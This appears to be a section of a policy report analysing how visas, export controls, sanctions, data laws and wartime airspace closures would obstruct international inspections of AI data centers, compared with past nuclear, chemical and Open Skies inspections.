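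After more than seventeen months, the agency cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is, or whether it is still in one place. The agency estimates that the uranium could be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Early in 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

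### Crossing the front line to Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022, and Ukrainian staff continued to run it under Russian control. Grossi wanted to send an IAEA team to check its safety and account for its nuclear material.

Both governments said they wanted inspectors there but disagreed about the conditions. In June 2022, Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, objected that a visit under occupation would legitimise the Russian presence. Russia wanted the inspectors to come through Russian-held territory, but Ukraine insisted on them starting from the Ukrainian side, because entering occupied land from Russia without Ukrainian permission breaks Ukrainian law and could suggest that Russia had a right to control the border.

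President Putin gave way on the route in an August telephone call with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. On 1 September, after almost six months of efforts to reach the plant, Grossi and his team crossed the front line from the Ukrainian-held city of Zaporizhzhia despite shelling that morning. Some of the team stayed, and the agency has kept staff at the plant since.

The agency then had to rotate the staff every few weeks, which required both armies to hold their fire along the road. Early in 2023 one replacement team arrived about a month late. In December 2024 a drone hit an agency vehicle during a rotation, without injuring anyone. In February 2025 fighting forced the agency to cancel a rotation. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

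In early March 2025 the agency brought in a new team through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty and accused Russia of forcing the change by making the usual road unsafe. The agency had chosen to keep its staff at the plant, which somewhat strained its relations with Ukraine. It maintained that the plant was Ukrainian regardless of the route its staff took.

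The agency could make this choice because its inspectors had no national claim on either side of the line. A government in Ukraine's position would find it much harder to send its own officials through Russian checkpoints.

### Disputes over Open Skies flights

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The observing state used airfields designated by the host, which could also require it to use the host's aircraft. Russia and the United States were both members, as were Finland, Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Denmark and Canada, which lie on the shortest route between Moscow and Washington. These six countries were not parties to New START. The Open Skies Treaty also provided for transit flights over other members.

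The main disputes concerned what an aircraft could do after it arrived. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also refused flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because the treaty barred aircraft from flying that close to a non-member's border and Russia regarded the two Georgian regions as independent states. Georgia did not accept this and stopped admitting Russian flights.

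From 2018 the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and ended overnight stops for Russian crews at two of its air bases. Crews need rest, so losing a stop can shorten a mission even when the airspace stays open. Russia responded by ending overnight stops at some of its own airfields. These restrictions resemble Russia's later complaint about New START much more than a refusal to admit inspectors would, because each side made the other's journeys harder but still allowed them. Russian aircraft still flew over the United States in 2019.

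Members had to agree each year how to distribute the flights. Because Russia and Georgia could not settle their quarrel, all members' regular flights stopped for the whole of 2018. They resumed in 2019, but that September Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight near a large military exercise.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, citing the Russian restrictions, and did so on 22 November. Russia then complained that America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share the data and not to block flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left on 18 December 2021, eight months before it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors.

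Russia had a stronger case here than under New START. It had legally lost its right to observe the United States, and its worry about the allies followed directly from their military ties. Under New START, it still had the right to inspect in August 2022.

### The IAEA's chartered flights in 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments closed their borders and airlines cancelled flights because of COVID-19. The IAEA needed to send inspectors to dozens of countries, and most inspectors normally flew on commercial airlines. No state was targeting the inspectors, but a closed airport in a transit country could stop a team just as a sanction could.

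The agency chartered aircraft for the first time in its history. It also kept some inspectors in the field longer than usual, had others quarantine before starting work, and relied more on its offices in Tokyo and Toronto. These measures took more time and money, and member states contributed extra funds. The agency kept up its most important inspections until ordinary flights gradually returned.

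The United States and Russia paused all New START inspections because of COVID-19, though they had far fewer inspections to arrange than the IAEA and had their own government aircraft. The IAEA's experience during the pandemic makes it harder to argue that inspections had to stop for more than two years.

### Who closed the way

| Case | Who raised the barrier | Time without normal access | What changed |
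|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1993 | Inspected state | Two weeks | Iraq gave way after an American strike |
| Syria, from 2021 | Inspected state | Nearly two years before a small team entered | The OPCW sent a smaller team; the government later fell |
| Iran, from 2025 | The war, then the inspected state | About three weeks of closed airspace; over 17 months at bombed sites | Flights resumed, but Iran still refuses access |
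| Zaporizhzhia, from 2022 | The occupying power and the fighting | Almost six months before the first visit; weeks for later rotations | Russia accepted one route; the IAEA later used another |
| Open Skies, 2014–2021 | Members in dispute with the observing state | A year without regular flights; other limits for longer | The United States and Russia left |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Governments everywhere, including transit countries | Months | The IAEA chartered aircraft |

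Russia's claim in August 2022 mainly concerned third countries, so it gets little support from Iraq, Syria and Iran, where the inspected government could have admitted the inspectors but chose not to. Those cases are more like Russia's closure of its own sites. Iraq is the closest match because it responded to restrictions on its own aircraft by turning away the inspectors' aircraft.

The pandemic posed the practical problem closest to the Russian case, because inspectors could not rely on being able to travel through the countries between their base and their destination. But those countries had closed their borders to almost everyone, whereas the flight bans of 2022 applied to Russia. The dispute over Zaporizhzhia also resembles the Russian case, because inspectors needed the consent of a government that controlled the route and had its own interest in the war.

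Open Skies is the only one of the six cases in which states inspected each other, so parity could be an issue only there. It is also the only one in which governments restricted inspectors because of a quarrel with the state that sent them, but those governments were members of the treaty and were mostly restricting flights over their own territory. In 2022, Canada and Finland were outside New START, were on the route and opposed Russia's war. No other case combines all of these features, so the Russian complaint is unusual and has some weight. However, UNSCOM, the OPCW and the IAEA all tried to send their teams, while Russia did not try to send its inspectors.

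## What an inspection of an AI data center would involve

UNSCOM, the OPCW and the IAEA each had a legal right to inspect before a government or a war obstructed them. As of early December 2026, no agreement in force gives inspectors from another country or an international body a right to enter a country's AI data centers, which house the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that international proposals for governing AI through its hardware were still at a "conceptual or early negotiation stage". Talks between the United States and China since then have not publicly touched on inspections.

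### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Washington and Beijing announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which give its purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps the usual term. Neither passage limits AI or provides a way for one side to check on the other.

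On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he still described the incident channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

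VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the US-China talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Visits to data centers would hardly help, because the agreement concerns who approves a military operation, which inspectors could not learn from the chips.

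After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would be hard to reconcile with admitting foreign inspectors to American data centers. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, also noted that the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, over Chinese objections.

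The closest thing to an outside check is an American arrangement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. The arrangement does not give China access to those companies or the United States access to Chinese ones.

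### What an agreement could limit

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, so many proposals use the total as a rough proxy for risk.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. That limit is severe, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold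 at 10²⁵ FLOP and imposes extra safety duties on models above it, not a ban.

An agreement could also limit the number of chips in one place. The draft treaty would forbid more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Other rules could apply to particular kinds of model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test, before releasing a new model widely, how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. To check such a rule, inspectors would have to establish which model, data and code the chips had run, so that they tested the right ones.

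Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing technical rules that achieve their political purpose is a separate and difficult problem. A FLOP limit, for example, becomes less restrictive over time because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

A lower compute limit would also require more frequent inspections. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, roughly half the peak speed of an H100 in low-precision arithmetic, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. They would need about four months to reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order that Trump has since revoked. Inspectors who came once a month could find a four-month training run in progress but would probably miss one that lasted a day. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors counted warheads that stayed on their missiles for long periods.

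### Why most proposals rely on visits

Ansari points out that existing rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain depend on companies reporting their own computing figures. Governments that distrust each other would want more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods and finds that most need years of research before they can be used. It argues that physical access to data centers could often replace the missing technology.

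An earlier 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues grouped methods by how much access they required. Some needed little or no cooperation from the suspected country, others needed its permission, and a third group depended on rules about the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including those of Wasil, Baker and both Scher teams. Seven provide for on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place because they suspect a violation there. The eighth proposal relies instead on licences, controls built into the hardware and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

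Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether the methods were technically feasible. They left legal and sovereignty problems aside, so they did not ask whether an inspector could get a visa or a flight.

### Counting the chips

The simplest inspection would resemble a stock check. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which each government declares where its AI data centers are, counts the chips in them and registers who owns them. Inspectors then visit a declared site and confirm that a random sample of the registered chips is there.

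If a data center has declared 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, the number the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, the chance falls to about 39 percent, and inspectors would have to check some 1,700 chips to raise it to 95 percent again. A strict limit would therefore require longer visits or larger teams.

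A chip count is accurate only on the day of the visit. Where routine visits would be too rare for inspectors to notice chips being moved, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors set up cameras and controls at the perimeter. They also recommend concentrating chips in a few facilities, which would mean fewer trips.

They consider this approach technically feasible today and estimate that a register of chips could be ready in less than a year. They expect the main difficulty to be political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

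### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip in its declared place may still be training a forbidden model. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have standing physical access to the chips, so in practice a team would have to live near each large site or visit very often. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant functions built into the chips would later reduce the number of inspections.

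Baker and colleagues want several independent checks, so that the failure of one does not leave a government blind. They list six:

- security functions built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

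Engineers could add some versions of the interception devices and sensors to existing data centers. Analysts would compare the equipment's records with the operator's declarations, and could rerun a sample of the declared work on separate chips to see whether the results matched. Since operators would fear the theft of their models, data and code, the equipment would have to protect these during the checks.

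The six methods vary widely in readiness. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and whether they will talk. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis is a working paper, published before formal peer review and based partly on 18 interviews with experts.

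Scher and Thiergart describe another device for chips already in use, a secure processor enclosed with each chip in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that could confirm a chip's location, and another year to produce it in quantity and install it, which would require temporary access to every chip. They also propose restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus access to the site and monitoring afterwards.

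Two 2026 papers continue research on this kind of equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring the link between a data center's clusters of chips and the outside world, instead of fitting a device to each chip or server. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws. According to TechRadar, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under American licences, so a method that worked on it would be relevant to a US-China agreement. Much more work would be needed to turn a laboratory measurement on one type of chip into equipment that two hostile governments would trust.

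Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and found that those most useful for checking a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are also the least developed. He cites one estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to get into enough chips. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative conditions. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against an operator trying to mislead it.

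### Inspectors at the start or at the end

The proposals differ on when inspections should begin. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors in at the beginning, because the devices that could replace them do not yet exist. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts international inspections near the end of a process that may take years or decades.

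His plan starts with national regulation. Auditors would receive ongoing, anonymised reports on the use of the largest data centers, and regulators might later visit to check that the reports were accurate and nobody had tampered with the chips. An international AI agency would then run safety tests, develop common safeguards and begin to monitor compliance. Trial audits and inspections of data centers would come in its fifth and last phase. Under a parallel agreement on chips, each advanced chip would get a unique identity in a register, and random audits would follow.

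Belfield's order is politically more realistic, since governments would get used to reporting before they admitted foreign inspectors. But he expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among allies, who would probably keep their borders open to each other, so trial inspections among them would reveal little about whether the system worked between rivals. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and because it starts with inspectors, it would depend on travel from the first day. They would punish countries that resist with measures including sanctions and visa bans, the kinds of measures that Russia blamed for keeping its inspectors at home.

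### What each method needs

Some methods require no visit to the data center. Satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts of power, equivalent to about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Those 10,000 chips are more than 600 times the 16 that the draft treaty would allow outside monitoring. Satellite images can help confirm that a declared site exists and is growing, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to other methods.

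A site's electricity use also roughly indicates how much computing it does. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power readings alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

Supplier records make it possible to trace many chips to their owners, because very few companies make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI has located the data centers for only about 15 percent of the total, although it concentrated on large sites.

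The table sorts the methods by whether foreign personnel must enter the inspected country. The readiness estimates come from the named proposals, but the sorting is a judgement based on how each method works.

| Foreign presence | Method | How often | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every check | Counting a random sample of declared chips | Each routine visit | Scher and Thiergart: feasible now |
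| At every check | Standing physical access to the chips | Continuous | Scher and colleagues: from the start of an agreement |
| At every check | Challenge inspection | When suspicion arises | Needs a treaty right more than new technology |
| At every check, unless by video | Interviews with staff | Periodic | Baker and colleagues: simple, but of uncertain value |
| To install and service | Cameras and perimeter controls | Continuous | Scher and Thiergart: feasible now |
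| To install and service | Limits on data links between groups of chips | Continuous | Scher and Thiergart: minor changes to existing technology |
| To install and service | Tamper-proof cases with a secure processor | Continuous | Scher and Thiergart: two to three years |
| To install and service | Interception devices and power sensors | Continuous | Baker and colleagues: need further research |
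| None | Satellite images | Repeated | Koopmanschap and Barten: reliable above 10 megawatts |
| None | Power use of a whole site | Continuous | Ansari: usable now for rough detection |
| None | Usage and billing records of cloud companies | Continuous | Ansari: usable now |
| None | Supplier records and a chip register | At each sale or transfer | Scher and Thiergart: register in under a year |
| None | Functions built into new chips | Continuous | Scher and Thiergart: at least two years |
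| None | Whistleblowers and intelligence | As information arrives | Baker and colleagues: available now, of uncertain value |

Several methods that need no visit would still depend on visits indirectly. A register is only as accurate as the declarations behind it, and a government that has never let anyone count its chips could declare any number. Functions built into a chip are useful only if the other side trusts the chip, which is why Belfield wants inspectors to look for tampering. The cloud companies that hold records are usually under the inspected government's authority.

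Supplier records may also become less useful for checking Chinese data centers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now makes almost all the world's most advanced processors, so a foreign government can learn a good deal about Chinese chips without going to China. But Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own supply chain, although he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, Chinese factories will hold the records of chips in Chinese data centers, and foreign inspectors will need Chinese visas to check them.

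Baker and colleagues want declared work to be repeated on separate chips, in small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Each government would probably want its own staff to guard or regularly inspect such a cluster, even one in a neutral country, and those staff would also need visas and flights.

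## How wartime measures would interrupt data center inspections

Inspectors of AI data centers would need the same visas and flights as the New START teams. They would also carry instruments that American export rules treat as sensitive and visit buildings owned by private companies. In the hypothetical case used here, the United States and China have agreed to inspections. Each has declared 30 data centers and may make 18 visits a year, the New START number. The agreement does not shield inspectors from other laws. A crisis over Taiwan begins while an American team is preparing to visit Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and a Chinese team is preparing to visit SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Both data centers are real, but neither government has offered them for inspection. The laws are also real, except for a few wartime measures that a government could take but has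 not.

### Entering the country

Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets the American president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners "for such period as he shall deem necessary." Another section lets him limit who may enter or leave the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026*. President Trump used both powers in December 2025 to bar or restrict travellers from 39 countries. The White House's *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* names Iran among the 19 countries under a full suspension, but does not list China or Russia. This ban would therefore not exclude a Chinese inspector on the basis of nationality.

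The White House's *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020) bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have worked for, studied at or taken money from institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of putting foreign technology to military use. The ban has no end date, but it applies only to student and exchange visas. It also exempts anyone the United States must admit under "applicable international agreements". For both reasons, it would not bar a treaty inspector on an official visa. In a crisis, a president could issue a broader ban without that exemption.

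A consular officer could refuse visas to Chinese inspectors without any new proclamation, because American law already makes a visitor ineligible if the officer has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is coming to spy or to evade export controls. China's best candidates for inspecting an AI data center would probably come from institutes with military links, just as American New START inspectors came from a Pentagon agency. During a crisis over Taiwan, an officer could easily find grounds for refusal in their files.

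Chinese law gives officials at least as much freedom. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets them refuse a visa, without giving a reason, to a foreigner who might endanger national security. It also lets them stop a foreigner from leaving during certain legal proceedings. In July 2025 the US government confirmed that China had barred a US Patent and Trademark Office employee from leaving after a private trip, reportedly because he had not mentioned his American military service on his visa application. Many American inspectors would also have served in the armed forces. Diplomatic immunity of the kind New START provided should protect them, but a team leader might still hesitate to travel.

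### Crossing the Pacific

Neither country bans the other's aircraft, so a closure is speculative, but states have the legal power to order one. Article 9 of the Chicago Convention lets a state close its airspace in an emergency if it treats all other states' aircraft alike, and Article 89 frees states affected by a war from the convention's limits. Governments also close their airspace to a rival without a declared war, as India and Pakistan did to each other in April 2025.

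Geography would help the two teams more than it helped Russian inspectors flying to Washington. The shortest path from Shanghai to San Francisco is about 9,900 kilometres and crosses Japan. An aircraft that left the East China Sea through the gap between Okinawa and Miyako and kept south of Japan's main islands would fly about 10,800 kilometres, only 9 percent farther, without needing a third country's permission. But the gap is less than 500 kilometres from Taiwan, and in this crisis warships and fighters would probably be operating there. A crew would find little reassurance in its legal right to fly over open sea if either navy had declared the area dangerous.

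### Bringing the instruments

An American team would need equipment to read chip identifiers, measure power and perhaps record data passing between chips. Some of this equipment would contain encryption or advanced chips, whose export the US Commerce Department controls. Exporters normally apply for a licence, and the government allows itself up to 90 days to decide, but New START inspectors gave only 32 hours' notice of a visit.

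Licence exceptions let companies export without applying for a licence. The exception closest to this case, GOV, is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* and covers four groups relevant to inspections.

| Users | Permitted purpose | AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate | Nuclear safeguards | Not covered |
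| US government agencies | Official use, and programmes with other governments | An American team is covered |
| Agencies of allied governments, Singapore, Taiwan and NATO | Official use | A Chinese team, or a body with China as a member, is not covered |
| OPCW | Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Not covered |

An exception to American export controls lets suppliers send equipment and software to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo. The agency may then take the equipment to any country, as long as it keeps control of the equipment and returns it when finished. The exception does not cover certain encryption products or goods on the American government's Very Sensitive List. Giving AI inspections to the IAEA would not bring those inspections under the exception, which covers only the agency's work to keep nuclear material out of weapons.

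The OPCW's exception also covers what inspectors learn. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in Tennessee. OPCW inspectors may receive such technology through "visual inspection" and conversation at a site, provided that business information is kept confidential. Chinese AI inspectors would have no such permission. They could probably count chips without learning anything controlled, since the outside of a server reveals little. But if a SpaceX engineer explained how the chips exchanged data during training, SpaceX might be exporting technology without a licence.

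American inspectors could take their own equipment to China under the government exception. Contractors could ship equipment to support an agreement with a foreign government, but only with written authorisation from the head of the responsible agency and only while the agreement was "in force and in effect". If China suspended the agreement, as Russia did with New START, contractors might no longer be able to send spare parts for monitoring devices already in China.

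#### When the instrument is a controlled chip

The AI chips for the trusted clusters on which Baker and colleagues would repeat declared work would be the hardest equipment to move. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* limits License Exception GOV to its provisions for the US government when advanced AI chips are going to China or to organisations headquartered there, "wherever located". Under GOV, an American agency could take its own Nvidia chips to Horinger, but an American company could not supply such chips to a Chinese inspectorate's laboratory in Geneva.

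Washington could still grant a licence, as it has for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers. In a crisis, it could stop granting licences, revoke an exception "without notice" and order a shipment in transit to turn back.

Exceptions for equipment "primarily useful for surreptitious interception" of communications are almost entirely limited to shipments to US agencies for official use. This restriction probably would not apply to devices that record data between chips, because inspectors would install them openly and with the host's consent, but a cautious manufacturer might want written confirmation before shipping.

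The Chinese team would face American restrictions on imported technology. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has had the power to block transactions involving communications technology from foreign adversaries, including China. Even if the department allowed a Huawei-built recorder, SpaceX would have good reason to refuse it on its network. An American device at Horinger would arouse similar suspicion.

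#### Chip controls as the grievance

Export controls on chips could also be the cause of the conflict between the two governments. The Council on Foreign Relations has warned that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain computing power that its own factories could not match before 2028 or 2029. If Washington stopped those sales during a crisis, Beijing could refuse inspections until they resumed.

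This would be a stronger argument than Russia's complaint about sanctions. Trade sanctions did not change the number of missiles New START allowed, whereas chip controls affect how much of the computing power allowed by an AI agreement China can build. Washington could answer that an agreement to limit computing power does not oblige one side to sell the other chips. It could add that the controls date from 2022 and that China knew about them when it signed. These answers would be convincing unless the agreement promised access to chips or China had accepted lower limits in return for that access.

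### Paying the bills

Under current law, American sanctions would not stop the Chinese team from paying for its journey. The president can block dealings with a foreign country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the act exempts payments "ordinarily incident to travel", including living expenses and the cost of arranging flights. The exemption would probably cover a hotel in Memphis and fuel for the return flight, but it might not cover a contract to install sensors. In a declared war, the president could use the Trading with the Enemy Act, which has no travel exemption.

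The US Treasury exempts the official business of the United Nations and its related organisations, including the IAEA and the OPCW, from many sanctions programmes. An AI inspectorate outside the UN system would not automatically be exempt.

China has used payment bans against companies that might help American inspectors. In December 2025, after the United States approved arms sales to Taiwan, China froze the Chinese assets of 20 American defence companies and barred Chinese organisations and individuals from dealing with them. If one of those companies had a contract to maintain monitoring equipment at Horinger, it could not legally hire a local electrician. Banks might also refuse legal payments, much as the card companies' withdrawal from Russia left Russian travellers without working cards abroad.

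### Getting through a private company's door

The clearest difference between a data center and a missile base is private ownership. The government that signed New START also owned the missiles and could order a base commander to open the gate. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, and the US Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that set out how inspectors could enter private chemical plants, including how the government could obtain a warrant if the owner refused. Congress has passed no equivalent law for data centers, so SpaceX could delay the visit by challenging it in court.

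A few companies would have most of this power to delay inspections. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All except Meta rent part of it to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers. A single inspection could therefore expose the work of customers who had never agreed to be inspected, and they might object too.

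Huawei is also a private company, but it would have far less room to resist a visit that Beijing wanted. American law poses a different problem at Horinger, because Huawei has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019. American suppliers need a licence for most exports to it, and licence exceptions are largely unavailable. A sensor that the American government owned and controlled might avoid this restriction, but the supplier would probably need a licence if the agreement required Huawei's staff to run it.

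Military work in data centers would give both governments a reason to keep inspectors out. New START inspectors visited bases that were expected to hold military secrets, and the treaty let the host cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A cloud data center may run military work alongside banking and shopping services. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military has used Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, including with Anthropic's Claude model. Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors measure activity in such a building during a crisis, even if the measurements revealed nothing about the content.

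### Taking the results home

Once inside, both teams would have to send home chip counts, power readings and perhaps copies of some declared work to rerun on their own chips. Since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. Chip counts are not personal data, but the copied work could include training data and users' conversations, which may contain a lot of it. The rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, so whether the Chinese team could take the copies would depend on the treaty's wording.

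Chemical weapons inspections show that the United States may keep evidence in the country even under a treaty it supports. The OPCW's export exception in the Code of Federal Regulations does not cover samples collected in the United States. In a data center inspection, the nearest equivalent to a chemical sample would be a copy of an AI training run, which would be much more valuable to a competitor.

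The American team would have to comply with China's Data Security Law and related rules, which require organisations to pass a government security assessment before they export "important data". Officials could classify the records of a large AI data center as important data. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security. Without immunity, an inspector could therefore be prosecuted for taking a year of power readings out of Horinger, even if the agreement assigned that work.

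### Sites in third countries and sites under attack

About 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures, which come from customs records and were published in October 2026, include the chips that China makes for itself. The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries, whose visa rules and flight bans would apply to inspectors.

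Companies may also use computers abroad, where their own government's consent to inspections is not enough. In April 2026 American controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent advanced chips abroad, as Epoch AI noted. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on such remote access in November. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, an American team would need Malaysian permission to inspect the building, even if Beijing supported the visit.

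The obstacles are greater for inspectors from a country under sanctions. Since November 2025 the European Union has generally issued only single-entry visas to Russians living in Russia. Russian inspectors visiting an American-owned data center in Finland every few months would need a new visa for each trip, unless Finland made an exception.

#### The strikes in the Gulf

War damaged AI infrastructure and closed airspace in the same region in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. According to The Stack, Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in places, water damage from firefighting. The company expected a long recovery. Reuters' *Amazon's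 cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reports that Iran's attacks also hit airports. The Network DNA (2026), a blog and so a weaker source, reports minor damage to Dubai's airport and the closure of its airspace.

Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the data centers. The Network DNA calls the damage collateral. Iran's Fars news agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centers played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon did not comment on the claim. Kahn writes that the strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a war.

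Inspectors due at one of these sites would have faced closed airspace. Even after it reopened, they could not safely have counted chips in a burnt or flooded hall, and the operator might not have known how many had survived. Amazon also advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East, according to Fortune (2026). That was sensible after an attack, but a company could give the same reason for moving a forbidden training run it wanted to hide. Moving a missile would take much longer and be easier for satellites to see.

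Attacks would also make governments more suspicious of inspectors. A data center's cooling units and generators often stand outside, and an attacker can shut the site down by destroying them. An inspection report identifying a site's essential equipment would help someone plan a strike. Governments would have a fear about inspections of Colossus 2 or Horinger similar to Iran's fear that the IAEA might assess bomb damage for the United States.

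### What the missing visits would cost

Under the hypothetical agreement, inspectors choose one of 30 sites at random for each visit. They may choose the same site twice, so operators cannot assume that a visited site won't be inspected again. Each visit has a 29/30 chance of missing a given site. After *n* visits, the chance that inspectors have visited it at least once is 1 − (29/30)ⁿ, which falls with each visit lost.

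| Visits completed a year | Chance of visiting a given site that year | Average gap between visits to the site | Chance of a visit during a four-month training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 46% | 20 months | 18% |
| 6 | 18% | 5 years | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 15 years | 2% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that visits are spread evenly over the year. The last column matters because even a very large training run can finish in four months. Even with the full 18 visits, a developer who hid one such run at one declared site would have more than an 80 percent chance that no inspector would visit before it ended. Inspectors who did arrive would also have to recognise the run. Random visits alone would therefore be a weak check on training, but would be more useful for finding missing chips, which might stay missing for years.

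If the Americans completed 18 visits and the Chinese only six because of visa delays or closed airspace, the Americans would have a 46 percent chance of visiting a given site and the Chinese 18 percent. Russia alleged a similar but larger inequality in 2022, when it said its inspectors could not in practice make any visits. When Russia closed its own sites, access became equal, but neither side could carry out inspections.

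### Unequal shares of computing power

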